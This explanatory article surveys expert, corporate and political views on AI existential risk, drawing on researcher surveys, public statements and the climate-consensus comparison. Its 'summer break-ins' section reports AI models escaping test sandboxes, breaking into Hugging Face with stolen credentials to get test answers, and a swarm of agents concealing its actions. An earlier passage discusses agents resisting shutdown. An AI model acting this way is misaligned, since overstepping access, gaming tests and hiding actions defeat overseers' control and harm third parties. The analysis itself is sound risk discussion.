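# Do Scientists, Business Leaders and Politicians Agree That AI Is an Existential Risk?

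## What would it mean for AI risk to be a consensus?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the field's early years. Some of the most cited living AI researchers, the heads of several leading AI companies and some politicians now say the danger is real. Others with equally good credentials call it implausible, remote, or a distraction from harms AI is already causing. In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that rogue AI could destroy humanity, the argument spread well beyond specialists. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described to general readers the two routes that experts usually fear: people using very powerful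 AI as a weapon, or people losing control of it.

A few terms recur in the dispute. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human control with no easy way to regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research written for governments, specifies that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens its user is misbehaving, but this is not loss of control in that sense.

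A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios has collected some of these estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called a godfather of AI, says 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

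Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different outcomes and periods. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome". *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton's is for extinction within three decades, and many other estimates have no date at all. Hinton also says that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess", so a p(doom) shows little more than roughly how worried someone is.

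### Possible, likely, and worth a law

People who argue over whether "the experts agree" about AI risk are often arguing about different claims. One claim is that an AI catastrophe is possible. A stronger claim is that it is likely enough, and near enough, to matter now. A further claim is that a particular policy, such as a licensing scheme or a pause in development, is the right response.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, shows how someone can accept the core of the worry without supporting policies that put extinction first. It agrees that a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal could come to treat humans as an obstacle, and that building one before solving that problem would be "extremely risky". Yet it advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, and it welcomes the shift away from existential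 risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

The commentary linked the two halves with a judgement that AI progress had slowed and superintelligence was remote. That judgement now looks wrong. A year later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described rapid and in some areas accelerating progress, and cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Someone could concede the point about timing and still oppose a pause, for instance because rival companies or countries would not pause.

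Surveys show the same split within individuals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to 119%, so at least about 19% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A news report that cited only one of the figures could make the group seem either alarmed or indifferent.

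A consensus can be scientific or political. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among qualified researchers that evidence establishes a claim. Political consensus is agreement among those who hold power, across parties or countries, that a problem is real and calls for government action. Each can exist without the other. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) gives the example of genetically modified crops. Decades of studies converged on the finding that approved crops are no worse for health than conventional ones, but people still argue about them, now mostly over ethics, economics and governance. Researchers can hope to settle whether an AI catastrophe is possible and perhaps how likely it is, but whether a law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks also depends on values, on which scientists have no special authority.

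### The climate yardstick

AI risk is usually compared to climate change, which is a useful comparison because researchers have measured how much scientists agree about it. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, dates official agreement to 1995. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that there was strong evidence of a human effect on the climate. By 2001 the IPCC was saying that most of the previous fifty years' warming was "likely" due to greenhouse gases.

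Official statements can hide dissent, so in 2004 Oreskes checked them against journal articles. She sorted 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 by their position on whether humans are causing climate change. Three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that they are, a quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none disagreed. *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), an erratum in *Science*, corrected her search term from "climate change" to "global climate change", so her sample was narrower than first reported.

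Volunteers for the website Skeptical Science later rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011, without seeing the authors' names or the journals. Of these, 66.4% took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6% endorsed a human cause and 0.7% rejected it. The well-known figure of 97% is the share endorsing a human cause among the abstracts that took a position. The raters accepted the consensus and might have read it into unclear abstracts, so the project also asked authors to rate their own papers. Of the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed a human cause, though only 14% of the authors asked had replied.

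The latest count, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 published since 2012. Part of the rise from 97% to 99% comes from a change in method, since the newer figure is a share of all papers, including those that took no position. By that method, the earlier abstracts also come out at about 99%. Both studies found very little published dissent.

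Political agreement came more slowly. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association ran a $510,000 campaign to recast global warming as "theory (not fact)". In 2003 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency still spoke of a lack of scientific consensus. As late as 2012, 57% of Americans denied that scientists agreed or did not know that they did. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, twenty years after the IPCC's finding. The Ethics Centre says of forty years of climate institutions, net-zero commitments and public money that "none of it is enough", but calls it enormous compared with what exists for loss of control of AI.

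The IPCC brought climate science and politics closer together by having governments approve its summaries line by line. As Velasco and colleagues point out, this gives all 195 governments a stake in the text. The process is slow and lets negotiators soften what scientists wrote. But a government that has approved a sentence about the cause of warming will find it hard to call warming a hoax later, although approval doesn't oblige it to act.

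### Why the method transfers poorly

In 2025, the United Nations set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which, according to SpaceDaily, aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming. Its 40 members are tasked with documenting where scientists agree and disagree. Their first report, published in July 2026, presents their "broad consensus", though members did not have to agree with every line. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In the announcement of the report (United Nations, 2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

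These are statements that a catastrophe is possible and that nobody has proved AI safe. The panel attached no probability to a catastrophe, and probably could not have. The climate counts concerned the cause of warming that instruments had already recorded, whereas the central claims about existential risk concern systems that nobody has built yet. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require AI systems with the capabilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy those systems where they could do real damage. Any claim that these conditions will be met is a forecast. Experts who find the scenario implausible reply that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the review in February 2026, existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities,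 though not at a level that would allow loss of control, which is consistent with both views.

Counting abstracts would not show whether researchers agree. Most machine learning papers are about making something work and would be counted as taking no position. The papers that do address extinction come disproportionately from people who took up the subject because it worried them, so even 97% agreement among those papers would be little evidence of a consensus in the field.

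It is also hard to say who the experts are. Three of the five academics in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no, but another five might well have split the other way. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, but Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), objects that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, any more than writing software makes someone an expert on cybersecurity. Field's results give this some support, since 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, basic to AI safety, that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

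Scepticism about AI risk isn't necessarily ignorance, though Yampolskiy comes close to treating it that way. He defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". This borrows the vocabulary of climate denial for a field where the consensus is itself in dispute. Field found a correlation between knowing the vocabulary of AI safety and worrying about AI, but the causation could run either way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. For the same reason, counting only safety researchers as experts would tend to select people who already believed in the risk.

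Holden Karnofsky went further in *AI Timelines*, written while he was co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and argued that there is no field to consult. The question of when AI will transform the world draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or credential covers all of them. Asking AI developers alone, he wrote, would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they know part of the subject but forecasting is a different activity. He agreed with sceptics that the people discussing the question were few, alike and insular. But he rejected their conclusion that everyone else should wait for a mature field to reach the kind of agreement that exists on climate, because the technology might arrive before then.

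The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* both describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they risk entrenching rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late. This is a reasonable argument against requiring consensus before making policy. However, it does not show that the feared outcome is likely, and the same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently frightening claim, so the case for AI risk in particular has to rest on other evidence.

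### Finding out what powerful people believe

The views of elites matter as well as those of scientists. Elites are people whose position gives them unusual influence over policy, such as company heads, politicians and senior officials. Evidence about what they think comes in three forms, each of which can mislead in its own way.

Anonymous surveys let people admit to views that would embarrass them in public, so an official can tick "extinction is plausible" without it appearing in the press. But the people who answer may not be representative. Field emailed 1,090 people and got replies from about one in ten, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. People who care about a subject are more likely to open an email about it, and the problem is likely to be worse with officials and executives, who are fewer and busier. The wording of the questions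 also matters a great deal, as the 77% and 42% results show. And because ticking a box requires no sacrifice, a survey is weak evidence of what a person would give up to reduce the risk.

Public statements have names attached, so they are easy to check and to hold against people later. The best known is a single sentence from 2023 that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists among its signatories Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The sentence commits its signatories to taking the risk seriously but not to any policy, which is surely one reason so many could sign. People also tailor public statements to their audience. A chief executive who calls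 the product dangerous is also implying that it is powerful, and a politician may be repeating what voters want to hear. Silence is even harder to interpret, since people decline to sign statements for many reasons.

Votes and spending are the best guide to priorities because they take more commitment than words, but they are a poor guide to beliefs. The leaders of an AI company that spends heavily on ever more capable models may doubt the danger, or they may believe in it but feel pressure from investors and rivals, which Axios describes at the leading firms. Similarly, an AI bill may cover child safety, jobs and competition with China as well as catastrophe, so a legislator can vote for it without fearing extinction. Another who does fear extinction may vote against it because they think it is badly drafted.

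## Do AI researchers agree that the risk is real?

AI researchers with strong views on existential risk sign statements like the one from 2023 or write articles calling the danger overblown. Most researchers do neither, so surveys are the best way to find out what they think. In one large survey, the typical researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad at 5%. In an even larger one, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. These results can both be right, because the first survey asked how likely a catastrophe is and the second asked what worries researchers most.

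### A 5% chance of the worst

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and has repeated the survey several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for October 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Participants received $50.

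In their main question on existential risk, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions, which differed in the cause or the time limit, and gave each respondent one at random. Everyone estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" in a separate question.

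| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Outcomes are "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% |

The median is the middle answer, so on most of these questions at least half of the respondents said 5% or less. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

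The second row of the table shows that the group's answers were inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI advances causing one in any way. Yet the people who saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

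Wording had an even larger effect on predictions of when AI will overtake people. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The question format mattered too. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point for the "every task" question 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away.

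Researchers whose answers shift by decades in this way do not have precise forecasts, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the future. The 5% is better read as a rough judgment that the danger is unlikely but not negligible. It also covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace lists this among the survey's limitations in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and notes some evidence that respondents had literal extinction in mind only a small part of the time.

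Most respondents (68%) thought that if AI became better than humans at everything, good outcomes would be more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The pessimists were similarly unsure, and 59% of them gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### What worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers about their concerns, because they thought asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository. They received 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of those invited. Over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

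One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk got 3%, less than hype about AI, which got 5.1%. One respondent wrote that the problem was not superintelligent AI going rogue but what people do with much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

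The 3% probably undercounts the people safety advocates would count as allies. O'Donovan and colleagues put 4% of answers in a separate category, "alignment and control", which covers whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control. Many safety advocates think loss of control is the main way an existential catastrophe would happen. Still, the two categories together make up at most 7% of answers.

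The UCL researchers were also more positive about AI than the public. Of the researchers, 87% thought its benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater. But people who hold the majority view may still think the risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

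The UCL team presented its result in a Responsible AI UK article headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That conclusion goes too far. Few people would name a house fire as their biggest worry, but most homeowners still want insurance. The 3% is good evidence about researchers' priorities but weak evidence about whether they think an existential catastrophe could happen.

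### One hundred invented researchers

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, thirty put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction at 1%, thirty at 5%, thirty-seven at 10% and three at 50%. The median is 5%, because the two middle estimates are both 5% when all 100 are ranked from lowest to highest. Forty researchers say 10% or more, a share within the range that Grace and colleagues found.

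If these 100 researchers were each asked what worries them most about AI, the three who see a 50% chance of human extinction would name extinction. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% would name fraud, because she thinks the catastrophe will probably never happen, while people are already using AI for fraud and propaganda. Those with lower estimates would name misinformation, jobs or privacy. The same beliefs would therefore produce a median risk estimate of 5%, but only 3% of the researchers would name extinction as their top worry.

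The real numbers are harder to reconcile than these. The mean estimate in the invented group is 7%, but in the real survey it was 14% for the next 100 years. At least half of the real respondents said 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 23%. It would be odd to worry more about misinformation than about a nearly one in four chance that humanity loses everything within a century.

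Some of the gap must arise because the surveys had different respondents, and because some people who fear a catastrophe describe it as malicious use or loss of control. But some researchers also seem untroubled by the alarming things they believe. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass people at all mental work soon, yet carry on as if nothing had changed. Researchers may answer a survey sincerely even if the belief they report has little influence on what they think about or work on.

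### Did the questions create the answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thinks that asking researchers for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity promotes the idea that it might. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but later regretted it.

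AI Impacts replies that the survey was not mainly about extinction. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and the main question on existential risk came at the end. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the final page, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers. Respondents could also answer 0%.

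This deals with the charge that the survey drove sceptics away halfway through, but not fully with Dietterich's point that a question can influence the people who stay. Someone who has never thought about extinction from AI, and has to put a number on it, may assume that the sensible answer is small rather than zero. A 2023 study by Karger and others provides some evidence for this. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people were asked in the usual way.

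AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were making this mistake. A person whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and is unlikely to answer 5%. Rounding also could not explain why many respondents said 10% or 50%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which suggests that the high estimates did not come from a lack of reflection. AI Impacts is right about rounding, but people without a settled view take cues from the format of a question, and the results on timelines show that AI researchers do this too.

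O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it wrongly treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that it hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. It also leaves no room for someone who would describe the risks of AI in other terms. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and so is more likely to ask about it.

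AI Impacts accepts that researchers' forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, and the survey showed that it was false. The second is that governments have to guess how dangerous a technology will be when they decide whether to regulate it, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are probably better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

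The criticism that the survey hides the variety in researchers' views applies more to how people quote it than to the survey itself. A median hides disagreement, but Grace and colleagues also published the spread of answers, which is very wide. The UCL question also hides variety, because it records only one worry per person. To learn whether researchers think a catastrophe is plausible, surveys have to ask them how plausible they find it, and a number is at least less ambiguous than "quite worried".

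### The people who did not answer

Only a small minority of the people contacted for each survey responded, and worried researchers may have been the most likely to reply. To test for this, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only about 10% said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", who had no obvious reason to take part out of concern for AI safety, the median estimate was also 5%.

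So safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5%. But the same check also shows that people who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as everyone else. They might have done so because 5% is a sensible first guess, or because it is the number people give when something sounds unlikely but serious.

Sceptics may also stay away on purpose, as Dietterich did. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Other biases run in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk. This evidence doesn't show what the other 85% would have said, but it makes a true median close to zero unlikely.

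The UCL survey is more exposed to the same problem. Its response rate was less than a third of AI Impacts', the UCL team paid nobody to take part, and AI Impacts complains that the team reported no attempt to measure whether the people who replied were typical. AI Impacts also objects that the team threw out a fifth of its completed surveys. According to the paper, the team kept only responses from people who had ticked a consent form. If worried people are keener to respond, 3% might even be too high. But people tired of hearing about extinction may have been just as keen to answer a survey from a team that wanted to hear about other things.

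### Tools or agents?

Field surveyed 111 people and found that many are both concerned about catastrophic risks and doubtful that AGI is near. He also found that their opinions fall into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users control. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster expect advanced AI to be more like an agent, or even a new species. They think that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems without anyone putting them there.

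These pictures clash most directly over the off switch. If AI is a tool, switching it off is no harder than closing a program, and the danger comes from whoever is using it. If AI is an agent with a goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. An agent that was capable enough might copy itself elsewhere or hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement with the statement about turning AIs off averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

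Neither camp has persuaded AI researchers as a whole. Among Field's respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, 35% that people can always turn them off, and 51% that drives for self-preservation will emerge. The clusters are also looser than their labels suggest. Field linked beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, so many people must hold a mixture of these views.

Views also vary with job and training. Safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average score of 1.6, compared with 3.3 from academics and 3.6 from people in industry. Safety researchers knew more about the theory of AI safety and somewhat less about the more technical parts of machine learning, such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Each side could therefore attribute the disagreement to the other's lack of knowledge. But Field surveyed only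 about ten safety researchers, and the AI Impacts results suggest that unfamiliarity is not the main reason people disagree. If it were, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject should have given a much lower median than 5%.

### How soon, and how fast

Some researchers think AGI is too far off to worry about. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Similarly, when the AAAI surveyed 475 of its members, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Someone who believes this can accept the whole argument about rogue agents and still think the problem can be left to the next generation.

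The view that AGI is too distant to matter has become harder to hold. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by November 2026 it was very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do any time soon. The surveys by AI Impacts, UCL and Field all took place before 2026, so they probably overstate how many researchers still hold this view. Those who have abandoned it haven't necessarily become more worried, since they may have concluded that AGI is close and will be fine.

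Many researchers already expect powerful AI, but expecting it does not make someone afraid of it. About half of the UCL respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they were more likely than the others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. To fear powerful AI, a person also has to believe that it will be hard to control or that people will use it to do terrible things.

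Forecasters also think the risk depends on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published in 2026, collected predictions from experts and from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and put the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people about five times higher with rapid progress. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of a group of eight large democracies that includes the United States, India and Germany would become authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about the pace of AI, the median forecast was that the number of authoritarian states among the largest economies would stay about the same.

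These forecasts can't be compared directly with the 5% from AI Impacts, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential. They do separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about whether it can be controlled, which a single probability combines. Two people may have very different estimates of the overall risk only because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. Their estimates should converge as evidence about progress comes in, but the estimates of people who disagree about control may not.

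### Inside the companies and outside them

The most extreme version of rapid progress is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to design a better successor, which designs a still better one, and so on. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave respondents a version of this argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

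Field interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025 and discussed the findings in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers broadly expected AI to go from assisting them to doing research on its own, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at the leading AI companies took the possibility of explosive progress more seriously than academics did.

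Field's earlier survey suggested the opposite. People in industry were the least worried group, and 36% of them wanted AGI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. But the survey had only 18 respondents from industry, so the gap amounts to two or three people. "Industry" also included any engineer who works with machine learning, such as someone building a recommendation system for a shop, and not only people training frontier models. The 25 interviewees were also a small, hand-picked group, and a researcher who agrees to a long conversation about AI building its own successor probably already finds the idea interesting.

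Company researchers could be better informed, since they see new models before anyone else and know how much of their own work AI is doing. They could also be biased. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join a company trying to make that happen, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a financial stake. Both explanations are probably partly true, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each matters while the companies keep their most advanced systems private.

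*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. Academics learned to value solid results over predictions. The essay's author saw this at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where the academics disliked speculative discussion about how to stop an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Yet the author thinks the argument that the risk is real no longer needs much speculation, because so many of the relevant capabilities already exist.

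### Where researchers agree

Specialists in AI risk list many of the same dangers as UCL. In 2026 a team led from MIT published a Delphi study of 272 such experts. In a Delphi study, participants give their judgements, see how the others answered and can then revise their own. According to MIT Sloan, even these specialists ranked the centralisation of power and the spread of sophisticated false information among the top risks, and they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They also thought that advanced AI could cause mass harm if its goals did not match human ones. Because they were selected for their expertise in AI risk, they are no more typical of AI researchers than the 111 national security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

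Ordinary AI researchers share those concerns. More than half of the respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In the UCL survey, researchers and the British public picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

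AI researchers also broadly support work on safety, including those who doubt that a catastrophe is coming. Grace and colleagues found wide agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority than it does, though it is easy for researchers to favor more research funding. Only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. In the AAAI survey, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

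Researchers agree less about what governments should do. Almost all of Field's 25 interviewees favoured making AI companies more transparent, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI systems must not cross. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In Field's 2025 survey, 51% wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, 42% wanted it "eventually, but not soon", and 7% never wanted it. About four in ten of the UCL respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

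*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That would be a little more than the 49% in Field's survey who wanted to wait or never build AGI. The difference might reflect a real change of mind after a year of rapid progress, but a different sample or different question wording could easily produce a gap of that size. Researchers might also want to slow down because of jobs, cybercrime or the concentration of power, without expecting extinction.

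## What do the people who run and staff AI companies say?

Unlike most AI researchers, Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic have signed a warning about extinction, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023. Executives from Microsoft signed it too. The one-sentence statement ranks extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers kept it short so that people who took the worst risks seriously could see how many others did too.

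Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Two weeks later LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and that any such machine would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He compared asking in 2023 how to make such a machine safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

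### A request for brakes

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed a longer statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They also write that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. These would include ways to check that rivals who promise to slow down have done so.

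The statement's signatories wanted the option of a pause, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and, this time, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. One version of the statement lists 1,171 names, Nolan reported more than 1,200 on July 29, and the total had passed 1,300 by early September. Signing was voluntary, so the number doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agrees with the statement.

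The 2026 statement names a policy, which the 2023 sentence on extinction did not, but it never mentions extinction, so its signatories could have quite different fears. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that humanity must slow down to survive. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI was changing society, so it would be wrong to count both men as believers in a high p(doom).

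### The summer break-ins

The July statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off. According to Nolan, two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the test answers were there. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

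Later investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research made the episode look worse. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that a swarm of about 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide what it had done.

Other companies soon had incidents too. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

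Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed insecure sandboxes for the rogue agents. He is partly right, particularly about Anthropic, whose staff had left the sandbox open. The testers had also deliberately removed some of the models' usual safeguards. But OpenAI's models found the gap in their sandbox themselves, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A better sandbox would have prevented the damage without changing what the models tried to do.

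People regained control fairly easily, so none of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it. The incidents matter to the debate because part of a hypothetical scenario, in which an AI pursues a goal by means its makers never intended, happened at several companies in one summer.

### A resignation and a reply

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

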